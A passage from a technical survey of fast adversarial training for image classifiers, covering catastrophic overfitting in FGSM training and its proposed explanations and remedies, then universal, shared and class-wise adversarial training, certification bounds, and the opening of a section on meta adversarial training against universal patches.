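In FGSM-RS, the random noise and the attack step share one budget of ε. For example, suppose ε = 8 in units of 1/255, the noise changes a pixel by +6, and the gradient is positive. A step of 10 brings the total change to +16, which is clipped to +8, so the attack contributes only 2 of its 10 units.

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, treat the noise as data augmentation, separate from the attack. Their method, N-FGSM, draws noise of up to 2ε, takes a step of ε from there, and does not clip around the original image. In the example, the pixel would move to +14 and stay there. Training images can therefore lie up to 3ε from the originals, well outside the threat model. In their tests, clipping reduced robustness considerably, and weaker noise let the collapse return at larger ε.

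Another approach recycles old attacks as starting points. Jia and colleagues found that training with two-step PGD never collapsed in their runs. Two-step PGD amounts to FGSM started from another FGSM attack, so they reasoned that a good start could prevent the collapse, and that earlier training already contains such starts. FGSM-PGI, the method of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), takes them from one of three places:

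- The perturbations of the previous batch, which belong to other images.
- The same image's perturbation from the previous epoch.
- A momentum term, which combines the same image's gradients from all previous epochs.

The momentum version stores a running sum of gradient signs and a starting point for every training image. At each visit it takes the FGSM step from the stored start, adds the new gradient sign to the sum, and moves the start along the sign of the sum for the next epoch. An extra loss term penalises the squared difference between the network's outputs at the start and at the attacked image. The method adds no attack gradients, but it needs memory for every training image.

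FGSM-UAP, which Pan, Li and Yao proposed in 2024, starts instead from a universal perturbation, a single change that fools the classifier on many images. The starting perturbation does not have to be specific to each image, so in principle the method needs much less storage.

### How the collapse unfolds

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using plain FGSM training with ε = 8/255. Robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Accuracy under ten-step PGD (PGD-10) fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. The network still resisted the FGSM attack it was training on, so nothing in the training loop indicated a problem.

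Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches, along with their running average. Two neighbouring checkpoints bracket the collapse:

| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout. Pan had to recompute the averaged network's batch normalisation statistics before each test, because the network scores no better than chance with stale statistics.

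Over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, the cosine between the two attack directions falls from 0.79 to 0.32 while accuracy under PGD-10 still holds, which gives a short warning. Images that the network classifies by a narrow margin then lose their robustness first. After the collapse, the network shows gradient masking. Its robust accuracy is 86% under a three-step PGD attack, but PGD-10 fools it almost every time.

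Averaging weights does not always prevent collapse. Pan examined 11 published CIFAR-10 runs that had collapsed, and in four of them the averaged weights also collapsed, 6 to 24 epochs later. The averaged weights also collapsed in all nine CIFAR-100 runs with usable records. Jia and colleagues found that averaging FGSM-RS weights gave 0.0% accuracy at the end of training, because collapsed weights eventually dominate the average.

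### Explanation 1: the loss stops being locally linear

Because FGSM is exact on a linear loss, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close to linear the loss is around each image. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the allowed set around it. In their FGSM run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch when the network collapsed. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

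"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" reproduced catastrophic overfitting in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies pixel noise, so tiny changes to the image switched many ReLUs on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the input gradients at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy, from 0.08 to 0.71. The paper could not identify individual filters responsible in deep networks.

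On this account, FGSM training works at first because networks with random initial weights have well-aligned gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also used it to explain why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help by training the network on perturbations from the whole allowed set, whereas FGSM alone reaches only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every perturbation moved to a corner. Accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so perturbations from outside the corners were not essential when the attack was strong.

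Their own explanation is that the random start, after clipping, shortens the average perturbation to about 7/255 per pixel, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. With early stopping, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35% accuracy against PGD, close to FGSM-RS (45.60%) and well above full-step FGSM (36.35%).

Other results contradict the claim about perturbation length. N-FGSM uses longer perturbations than FGSM-RS and avoids the collapse. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, Andriushchenko and Flammarion themselves saw FGSM-RS collapse after three epochs at ε = 6/255, while plain FGSM did not. They did not repeat that experiment with several random seeds. The link to linearity is better supported, since De Jorge and colleagues found that networks trained with N-FGSM keep a smooth loss surface. They suggest that the strong noise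 itself smooths the loss.

The remedy that follows from this account, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32/255, but it made training about three times slower because it has to differentiate a gradient. Its success may also depend on the settings. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with GradAlign collapsed in all three runs at 16/255.

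### Explanation 2: the attack starts to help the classifier

When the loss surface is curved, a full-length FGSM step can pass over the peak and land at a point where the loss is lower than at the start. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls such points abnormal adversarial examples. A few of them appear before catastrophic overfitting, while training still seems normal. Training on them distorts the classifier further, which produces more of them. The proposed remedy, AAER, adds a penalty that discourages them and requires little extra computation.

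Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found a related pattern they call epsilon overfitting. They attacked a collapsed network, trained at ε = 8/255, with FGSM steps of different sizes. Accuracy stayed high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to classify correctly at roughly the distance the training attack reaches, and a multi-step attack can stop at a smaller distance.

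This explains why accuracy on attacked images can exceed clean accuracy, which lost linearity alone does not account for. But it leaves the origin of the first abnormal examples largely unexplained, and penalising such examples does not always prevent failure. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, Teymourian and colleagues measured 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network trained with AAER.

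### Explanation 3: the weights drift where the training loss is flat

Pan investigated why training does not recover after the collapse. For each of 12 checkpoints around the collapse, Pan interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the current weights and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along any path, but on the paths that ended after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% in relative terms.

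If the loss is nearly flat in this direction, its gradient does little to bring the weights back. Random variation between batches can then move them away, while the running average cancels much of that movement. The one-coordinate network, where FGSM training leaves the harmful weight unchanged, is a small example of the same problem.

This account explains why the network does not recover and why its average can stay robust for a while, but it has two weaknesses. First, the drift should cancel in the average only if it has no steady direction, and Pan concedes that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, the method used for these measurements. Second, the loss may look flatter than it is because Pan's protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads 40% of the target probability evenly over all classes. With ten classes, the loss is about 1.44 for a perfect fit and 2.30 for a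 uniform guess, so a 7.5% change covers about a sixth of that range.

### Explanation 4: the network learns a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a classifier respond to a particular pattern, called a trigger, instead of the image's normal content. Zhao and colleagues argue that FGSM perturbations act as triggers in a collapsed network. FGSM computes its perturbation from the label and the network's own gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about the correct class. The network can then classify the image from the perturbation alone.

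To test this, they estimated the average perturbation for each class and added a term that discouraged perturbations from resembling it. At ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, this raised FGSM-RS's accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training from 0.00% to 14.76%. They also borrowed a defence against backdoors, fine-tuning collapsed networks on clean images for one epoch. This restored stable training, but they report that the collapse tends to come back.

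The backdoor account explains why the network classifies both attacked and clean images well, but it fits other evidence less easily. Within a class, FGSM perturbations were less alike than PGD perturbations, whereas a fixed trigger for each class would suggest the reverse. In collapsed networks, the perturbations for different classes also overlapped almost completely. Zhao and colleagues answer that the trigger is only a weak part of each perturbation. They argue that single-step attacks produce the trigger because one step restricts the directions an attack can take, but their evidence for this is indirect and comes from similarity measurements.

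They also found that collapsed networks contain outlier weights far larger than their layer's average. Their lasting remedy is a penalty that stays small until a weight differs from the layer's average size by about ten times that average, then grows exponentially. This penalty kept all three FGSM-RS runs stable, with 15.70% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas a standard penalty on squared weights did not prevent collapse.

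Pan's evidence suggests a more diffuse change. Pan took the fifth of the weight blocks that had changed most and restored their healthy values, but accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Both findings could be true if most layers contain a few outliers. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the collapsed network almost completely forgets the features that several classes share.

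### Resetting to the averaged weights

Pan's remedy uses the running average as a backup copy. At each epoch:

1. Measure accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images and record the best value so far.
2. If the current value is more than 8 points below the best, replace the weights with their running average and continue training.
3. Wait at least three epochs between resets, and allow no more than five in total.

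The method adds no attack computation because the training protocol already runs this PGD test to choose the final model. PGD accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, but it fell at least 9.6 points in the first epoch of a collapse. The choice of threshold strongly affects the result. In one run, a threshold of 8 gave 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, when the collapse had already affected the average, and gave 7.94%.

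The reset also works only if the average stays robust. Plain FGSM training with resets reached only 38.34%. Pan therefore designed a base method that computes the label loss on clean images and adds two terms that pull the outputs on attacked images towards those on clean ones. One term compares the outputs image by image, and the other treats the differences across the whole batch as a matrix. A full run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training.

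Without resets, this base method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. The collapsed runs scored about 7.5% under AutoAttack, and the other two averaged 50.67%. With resets, none of the four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45%. However, only one of them triggered a reset. The other seed that had collapsed without resets did not collapse when Pan ran it again, even though no reset was triggered, so that run is not evidence that resets work. Pan also notes that zero collapses in four runs are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

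The best evidence for the mechanism is a control in which Pan reset the weights at a fixed epoch without any detector, and the same seed recovered to 49.99%. One collapsed run kept high accuracy on the held-out images while losing its robustness on the test set, so a reset based on those images would miss this kind of failure.

Pan reports the highest AutoAttack accuracy among fast methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Pan did not retrain any of the rival methods, and took all their scores from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which Pan wrote with Xin Yao. The reported runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet never triggered a reset, so those scores come from the base method alone.

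### SORA: choosing the step from the curvature

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the length of the single step so that it does not pass over the peak of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the starting point, p its sign, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Near the starting point, the loss after a step of size α is approximately

L(x + αp) ≈ L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α² pᵀHp

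Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient values, which is the slope along p. If the loss curves downwards, its peak is at α = −‖g‖₁ / pᵀHp. Computing H is too expensive, but a second gradient g′, measured a distance s along p, gives pᵀHp ≈ (p·g′ − ‖g‖₁)/s. Substituting this gives

α* = s / (1 − v), where v = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

The number v compares the slope after the step with the slope before it. On a linear loss, v is 1, and it falls as the loss flattens. SORA fixes s at 0.02 and caps α* at 2ε. With ε = 8/255, the cap of 16/255 applies when v is above about 0.68. At v = 0.5 the step is about 10/255, and at v = 0 it is about 5/255.

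Each training step then works as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to ε to the images and compute g and p.
2. For each pixel value, draw a random step between 0 and α*, and move that far along p. Clip only to the valid range of pixel values.
3. Compute the weight gradient and g′ in a single backward pass, and update the weights.
4. Update a running average of v, giving the newest value a weight of 0.05, and use the average to set α* for later batches.

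As in free training, the second gradient takes almost no extra computation because it comes from the pass that updates the weights. The step size is computed from slightly earlier weights and different images. Teymourian and colleagues argue that this does little harm, since the weights change slowly and the collapse affects all images at once. The cosine between g and g′ also serves as a warning. In one FGSM run, it began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

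SORA's main advantage is on harder data. With the same settings throughout, it reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, against 1.90% for N-FGSM, and its clean accuracy was 10 points higher. Its lead was smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where it reached 18.56% against 15.52%. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the other methods but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10.

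The curvature rule matters less on CIFAR-10 than on PathMNIST. On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at its cap for almost the whole run, so SORA behaves much like N-FGSM with a random step length. On PathMNIST, the step size changed throughout training, and removing the rule cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing only the random choice of step for each pixel left accuracy at 45.35%, so most of the benefit on this dataset comes from the adaptive step length.

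## One perturbation for all inputs: universal adversarial training

PGD training and its single-step relatives compute a separate attack for every training image. Some attackers cannot tailor the attack to each image and need a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works across many images. For example, a semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens adds much the same pattern to every picture, and its designer does not know what the pictures will show. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2017 that one small perturbation can fool an ordinary image network on most photographs. Universal adversarial training (UAT) trains a network to resist such patterns by alternately updating the weights and one shared perturbation.

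### The universal objective

The objective differs from Mądry's only in the order of the maximum and the average:

min over θ of max over δ in S of E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker now picks one δ for the whole data set instead of one for each input. The average then includes inputs on which that δ has little effect, or even helps the classifier.

Using one perturbation for all inputs weakens the attack, as the linear classifier with weights (2, −1) shows. An attack with ε = 0.1 can shift this classifier's scores by at most 0.3. The earlier input (0.5, 0.2) from class +1 and a second input (−0.5, −0.2) from class −1 both have a margin of 0.8, and per-input attacks cut both margins to 0.5. A shared perturbation shifts both scores by the same amount in the same direction, so if it reduces one margin, it increases the other equally.

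| Attack | Margin, class +1 | Margin, class −1 | Mean logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| One shared perturbation | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.381 |
| One perturbation per input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

The shared attack raises the loss by 0.010, about a tenth of what the per-input attacks achieve. This gain depends on the curvature of the logistic loss, which rises more for the shrinking margin than it falls for the growing one. At δ = 0 the gradients for the two inputs cancel exactly, so a shared FGSM step from there would have no direction.

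Training on the shared attack also limits weight growth less than training on per-input attacks does, so the classifier keeps more of what it would have learned from clean images. With a learning rate of 1, one step raises the sum of the absolute weights from 3 to 3.081 on the shared attack, 3.093 on clean images and 3.038 on the per-input attacks.

*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) proved that this ordering always holds. The worst universal loss is at least the clean loss, because the attacker may choose δ = 0. It is at most the average per-input worst case, because a per-input attacker could use the universal δ on every input. PGD training therefore minimises an upper bound on the universal loss and should defend against universal perturbations too, but its objective is stricter than this defence requires because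 it includes attacks that a universal attacker cannot make.

That drawback grows with ε, and universal attacks usually use a large ε. On ImageNet it is typically 10/255, whereas per-input attacks of 2/255 often do considerable damage. At the time, nobody had an ImageNet network that withstood per-input attacks of 10/255.

### Finding a universal perturbation quickly

Moosavi-Dezfooli's attack processes the images one at a time. Whenever the current δ fails to fool the classifier on an image, the DeepFool subroutine finds a small extra change that moves the image across the decision boundary. The attack adds that change to δ and projects the result back into the allowed set. The procedure is slow and may never converge.

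Early defences computed a few perturbations this way, fine-tuned the network on them and sometimes repeated the cycle. Mummadi and colleagues judged the gains slight, probably because the network overfits to a fixed set of perturbations. In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) called it unfeasible to compute a new perturbation for every weight update, since a universal perturbation took several orders of magnitude longer to make than a per-input one.

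Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, greatly reduced the computation needed for the attack by treating it as ordinary stochastic optimisation. Each step computes the average gradient of the loss with respect to δ over a batch of images, moves δ in a direction that increases the loss, and projects it back into the allowed set.

The average loss has a flaw as a target, because the cross-entropy has no upper limit. Suppose one perturbation drives a single image out of ten to a loss of 30 and leaves the other nine at 0.1. Its average loss is 3.09. Another perturbation fools eight of the ten with a loss of 3 each and leaves two at 0.1, for an average of 2.42. The attack would prefer the first, which fools one image, to the second, which fools eight. Shafahi and colleagues therefore clip each image's loss at a cap β:

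L̂ = min( L(θ, x + δ, y), β )

With β = 9, the two averages become 0.99 and 2.42, and the attack picks the right one. On Inception-V3, an ImageNet network, the attack with β = 9 was stronger than the attack without clipping. The loss is clipped only in the attack, and the training objective uses the ordinary loss.

On two other ImageNet networks, with the same 5,000 images and ten passes over them, the new attack ran about 20 and 6 times faster than the DeepFool method. It also lowered accuracy on the first network, Inception-V1, from 69.7% to 19.8%, while DeepFool lowered it only to 40.7%. The new attack improved markedly once it had more images than there were classes.

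### Updating the weights and the perturbation in turn

UAT keeps one perturbation δ for the whole of training. For each batch:

1. Add the current δ to every image and update the weights once, to reduce the loss.
2. With the new weights, compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to δ.
3. Move δ by ε along the sign of that gradient and clip it to the allowed set.

The search for the attack is spread over the whole run, without the usual inner loop, and each step starts from the δ produced by earlier batches. The longest useful step is ε. If δ starts at zero, a step of ε means that each of its pixel values is always −ε, 0 or +ε, and two consecutive batches can reverse δ completely.

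Shafahi and colleagues also tried updating δ with the raw gradient or with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each coordinate. They compared the rules by measuring the network's accuracy just before and just after each update of δ. The sign rule reduced accuracy the most, while the raw gradient barely reduced it.

UAT needs two backward passes per batch, about twice the work of clean training. The faster version needs one, because it computes the gradients for the weights and δ in the same pass and updates both at once. The argument for doing so is that δ should hardly depend on any one batch, so the order of the updates should matter little. Several of the same researchers later built free adversarial training on these simultaneous updates.

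They trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255:

| Training | Clean | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| FGSM | 91.42% | 51.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.25% | 86.1% |
| UAT, Adam rule | 94.28% | 91.6% |
| UAT, sign rule | 93.50% | 91.8% |
| UAT, low-cost | 93.5% | 86.1% |

PGD training does better here than its place in the table suggests. The universal attack lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only 1.15 points, compared with 1.7 points for the UAT network. UAT is more accurate under attack because its clean accuracy is higher, as expected from the inequality. It also needs only about a quarter of the computation of PGD training. The low-cost version loses 7.4 points under attack, so the order of the updates matters somewhat.

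It matters more on ImageNet. With ε = 10/255, AlexNet, an early and fairly small network, gave these results:

| Training | Clean | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| UAT | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| UAT, low-cost | 48.4% | 28.3% |

UAT lowered AlexNet's clean accuracy by seven points, a far larger drop than for the CIFAR-10 network. A much deeper ResNet-101 did better, with 74.43% accuracy under universal attack after UAT, compared with 7.23% after clean training.

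UAT gives some protection against per-input attacks, although training never uses one. Under 20-step PGD, the CIFAR-10 network trained with the sign rule kept 17.21% accuracy. That is well below what PGD training achieves, but FGSM training, which takes about as much compute as UAT, gives no such robustness. The Adam rule gave only 2.57%, so the benefit depends on how strong δ is during training. The UAT network scored higher under FGSM (37.3%) than under PGD, which is the normal order and no sign of gradient masking. But nobody ran AutoAttack on it, and its true robust accuracy may be lower.

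As an unwelcome side effect, per-input adversarial examples made on the UAT network fooled the other networks in the study more often than examples made on any other network. The other networks' accuracy averaged 35.4% on these examples, against 56.8% on those from the next most transferable source. An attacker without access to a target network could train a substitute with UAT and use examples made on it against the target.

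### One attack for a group of images

Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a perturbation updated once per batch can keep up with the changing weights. Their method, shared adversarial training, computes perturbations from scratch for every batch, as PGD training does. It splits the batch into groups of s images and runs PGD on each group's average loss to find one perturbation for the whole group.

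With group size s = 1, the method is PGD training. Doubling s can only weaken the attack, because the perturbation chosen for a merged group could also be used for each of the two smaller groups. The loss that training minimises therefore falls towards the universal loss as s grows, and never drops below it if PGD comes close to the best attack for each group. In the linear example, the loss is 0.474 for s = 1 and 0.381 for s = 2, which is already the universal loss for that pair.

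Each image in a group pushes the shared perturbation in a different direction. To keep one image from dominating, Mummadi and colleagues also cap each image's loss at about 1.61, so the attack cannot raise it further by pushing the probability of the correct class below 0.2. A second setting, σ, controls how the loss on attacked images is mixed with the loss on clean images.

To measure robustness, they fixed the damage and looked for the weakest attack that causes it: the smallest ε at which a universal perturbation makes the network misclassify 75% of images. A network with clean training, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, had 93.25% clean accuracy and failed at ε = 14.9/255. Fine-tuning it with training attacks of ε = 14/255 and σ = 0.7 gave:

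| Group size s | Clean accuracy | Smallest successful universal ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (PGD training) | 78.75% | 54.0/255 |
| 8 | 85.70% | 45.1/255 |
| 64 | 89.94% | 44.1/255 |

At the same settings, a larger group gives higher clean accuracy but lower robustness, so it is fairer to compare networks with similar clean accuracy and let the other settings vary. At about 90% clean accuracy, PGD training withstands universal perturbations up to about 38/255, groups of eight up to 37/255 and groups of 64 up to 44/255. Only the large groups beat PGD training, and the benefit levelled off beyond 64. The measurements are noisy: in one series of PGD-trained networks, the threshold rose from 56/255 to 93/255 and then fell to 64/255 as the training ε increased. A lead of 6/255 at a single setting would mean little, but groups of 64 came out ahead over the whole range of clean accuracies that Mummadi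 and colleagues considered useful.

On 200 ImageNet classes, groups of 32 tripled the threshold, from 8.4/255 to 25.6/255, for about five points of clean accuracy.

Training with larger groups can make a network less robust to per-input attacks, as an experiment on street scenes shows. The network labels every pixel, and the attacker tries to make it output a chosen false scene. Mummadi and colleagues tuned PGD training and shared training to perform similarly on clean images. Shared training raised the universal perturbation needed for the attack from 62.5/255 to 111.7/255, but lowered the per-input perturbation needed from 11/255 to 5.9/255. Their explanation is that a per-input attack can both add features of the false scene and erase real edges, while a universal perturbation can only add features because the attacker does not know where the edges will be. Shared training therefore makes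 the network better at resisting additions but more vulnerable to erasure.

Shared training is slower than UAT because it runs as many attack steps as PGD training and so takes just as long. It is still unclear whether the extra computation makes classifiers more robust than UAT does, because neither research group tested the other's method and their measures of robustness differ.

### Training against every earlier perturbation

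UAT trains only on the latest δ, so the network could in principle lose its resistance to patterns it was trained on thousands of steps earlier. Pérolat and colleagues guard against this by keeping all the perturbations. They describe training as a game between a classifier and a "conman", who picks one perturbation for the whole data set. They use fictitious play, a method from the 1950s in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves.

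Played exactly, the method would store every classifier it ever trained and choose one at random for each prediction. Pérolat and colleagues approximate that with a single network. Each round goes as follows:

1. Train the network for several thousand steps on the clean data and on copies of the data shifted by each perturbation collected so far.
2. Run projected gradient ascent on the current network to find a new universal perturbation.
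3. Add it to the collection. Storing it takes no more memory than one image.

Their formula weights older data more heavily. In the fourth round, the clean images carry about 62% of the loss, and the three perturbations found so far carry 22%, 12% and 5%, with the newest last. Giving each new perturbation so little weight may help clean accuracy, but it also delays the network's response to the current attack. The search takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, each round used 20,000 attack steps for 10,000 weight updates.

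They tested each network on a perturbation it had not trained on. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, twice the usual limit, fictitious play was the only method that gave any robustness, and it had better clean accuracy than PGD training. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, its accuracy under attack almost matched its clean accuracy. It also improved robustness on ImageNet and against universal patches, which overwrite a region of the image instead of adding to all of it. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021) later found that UAT improved robustness against universal perturbations but not against patches.

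Mummadi and colleagues reran fictitious play on CIFAR-10 and came to a less favourable view. PGD training and shared training both gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness, and fictitious play took 3,840 seconds per pass over the data, compared with 189 for shared training. They tried PGD training at nine values of ε up to 26/255, which probably explains why it did so much better in their experiments. Their version of fictitious play made its perturbations with the DeepFool attack instead of gradient ascent, though they report that it roughly reproduced the original trade-off. On this evidence, storing old perturbations is not worth the extra training time. The case for it would be stronger if UAT networks lost robustness to earlier perturbations, but none of these experiments measured that.

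### One perturbation per class

A universal perturbation harms some classes more than others. In the linear example it lowers the margin of one class and raises that of the other. Mummadi and colleagues saw something similar in an undefended ImageNet network, which put nearly all perturbed images into the same wrong class. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that their universal perturbation lowered accuracy on every CIFAR-10 class except birds. With a separate perturbation for each class, accuracy fell to around 10% or below in all ten.

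Their training method keeps one δ per class and adds to each image the δ of its true class. It takes the gradients for the weights and the perturbations from one backward pass, as low-cost UAT does. On CIFAR-10 it stores ten perturbations instead of one. An attacker who does not know the class of a future image cannot tell which δ to add, so the class-wise perturbations serve only to make training harder.

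For a two-class linear classifier, they would make training exactly as hard as per-input attacks do. The worst change for an input there depends only on its class and the signs of the weights, so class-wise and per-input attacks coincide. Deep networks behave differently. On a wide ResNet, class-wise training reached 94.9% clean accuracy and 94.8% under universal attack, compared with the 93.5% and 91.8% that Shafahi and colleagues had reported for UAT. Benz and colleagues also reimplemented UAT, since its code was not public, and ran both methods in the same setup:

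| Data and network | UAT, clean | UAT, attacked | Class-wise, clean | Class-wise, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.7% | 88.5% | 93.6% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 94.4% | 89.8% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 66.8% | 70.3% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 76.0% | 71.8% | 77.1% | 74.0% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, wide ResNet | 89.0% | 81.3% | 91.0% | 90.4% |

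Accuracy under attack rises by 1.4 to 9.1 points, and clean accuracy barely drops. Much of the improvement came from the classes that were weakest under UAT, such as birds, cats, deer and dogs. The gain is smaller on CIFAR-100, possibly because each class has a tenth as many images and each δ is therefore trained on less data, but Benz and colleagues did not test that explanation.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a related method that builds a perturbation for each category and runs the attack and the weight updates in parallel to save time. The survey reports better accuracy under universal attack with less computation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

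### How much of this robustness can anyone prove?

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a class-wise network that loses 0.1 points under attack is not necessarily almost immune. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, computed lower bounds, which no universal perturbation can push accuracy below. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the guaranteed accuracy was 0.87% for a UAT network and 1.51% for a class-wise one.

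The true figure lies between 1.51% and 94.8%, a range too wide to be much use. The certified figure is low partly because the certificate lets the attacker choose a new perturbation for every five images, as in shared training with a group size of five, and partly because its bounds are loose. A PGD-trained network gets 0.0% from the same certificate, although its robustness to per-input attacks has held up well under testing. The low figures mean that nobody can yet prove these networks robust, but they are only weak evidence that the networks are fragile.

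Xu and Singh's own method, CITRUS, trains for the certificate. It starts from the observation that a perturbation matters to a universal attacker only if it fools several images. For each batch:

1. Compute a PGD perturbation for every image.
2. Add to each image the perturbations made for the other images in the batch, leaving out its own.
3. Around each result, draw a small box of possible inputs and compute limits on the network's outputs over that whole box.
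4. Update the weights to reduce the worst loss that those limits allow.

The CITRUS network had a certified accuracy of 39.88% and a clean accuracy of 63.12%, more than 30 points below UAT's. When Xu and Singh put each image's own perturbation back into training, clean accuracy fell almost 13 points to 50.24%, while certified accuracy against universal attacks rose only to 40.06%. This is the clearest measurement of how much clean accuracy is lost by defending against per-input attacks when only universal ones matter. CITRUS's running time grows with the square of the batch size, which limits it to small batches.

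### Recent work

Researchers have done little since then on training image classifiers against universal perturbations. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 makes the attacks stronger. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) adds two inner minimisations to the search for δ. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) searches with an evolutionary algorithm. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, extend universal attacks to data such as loan applications and network traffic, where a change must respect relations between the features. They cite UAT as a defence that scales but do not train a model with it. Universal perturbations also serve in training as starting points for single-step attacks, as in FGSM-UAP.

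The main exception among defences is *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025), which does not use universal perturbations in training. Sun, Sun and Zhao found that targeted universal perturbations, which push every image into one class of the attacker's choice, lower the entropy of a network's deep layers, meaning that a few units dominate the activity. Their method fine-tunes a finished network on at most 5% of the training data. For each image, an inner loop of gradient steps looks for a small change that lowers the entropy of a late layer, without needing a target class. The network then trains on both the clean and the changed image.

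Over seven networks, the attack's success rate fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 12.6% to 69.3%. Clean accuracy fell by about two points, and the repair took 19 minutes on average. Sun and colleagues compared other kinds of fine-tuning on six networks:

| Fine-tuning on | Accuracy under attack | Attack success | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten precomputed universal perturbations | 47.6% | 22.3% | 0.0 points |
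| Per-input PGD attacks | 29.5% | 45.5% | −16.8 points |
| TRADES | 81.6% | 2.2% | −11.0 points |

The first row shows again that a fixed set of perturbations gives only partial protection. TRADES was more robust than the new method but lost 11 points of clean accuracy. The comparison leaves out UAT, the natural baseline, whose perturbation changes throughout training. The main tests also appear to reuse perturbations made for each network before its repair. An attacker who could see the repaired weights would make new ones, so the 2.8% is probably optimistic.

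Two other recent papers are closely related. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train an attack once, freeze it and reuse it to train other classifiers, but their attack is a network that produces a different perturbation for each image. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) trains against a universal attack, on text. It fine-tunes a classifier over 100 rounds of attack and defence, each adding more trigger phrases that work on many inputs. Accuracy on the attacked texts rises overall but swings widely from round to round.

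## Meta-learned attacks: meta adversarial training

Meta adversarial training (MAT) keeps a large pool of starting points for attacks, whereas UAT keeps a single perturbation. For each image, MAT refines one starting point in several steps. It uses meta-learning to improve the pool, so that a few steps from a starting point produce a strong attack. Jan Hendrik Metzen, Nicole Finnie and Robin Hutmacher proposed MAT in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, where they also found UAT ineffective against patches.

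### Why a fresh patch at every step costs too much

The attacker may give the pixels of a universal patch any value. Its position usually varies at random, so the patch has to work wherever it lands. The training problem is the universal objective with that random position added:

min over θ of max over ξ of E[ L(θ, F(x, ξ, r), y) ]

Here ξ is the patch, r is its random position, and F is the function that pastes the patch onto the image x. The average covers both images and positions, so a reliable search for ξ takes many steps. The best ξ also depends on the weights θ, which change at every update.

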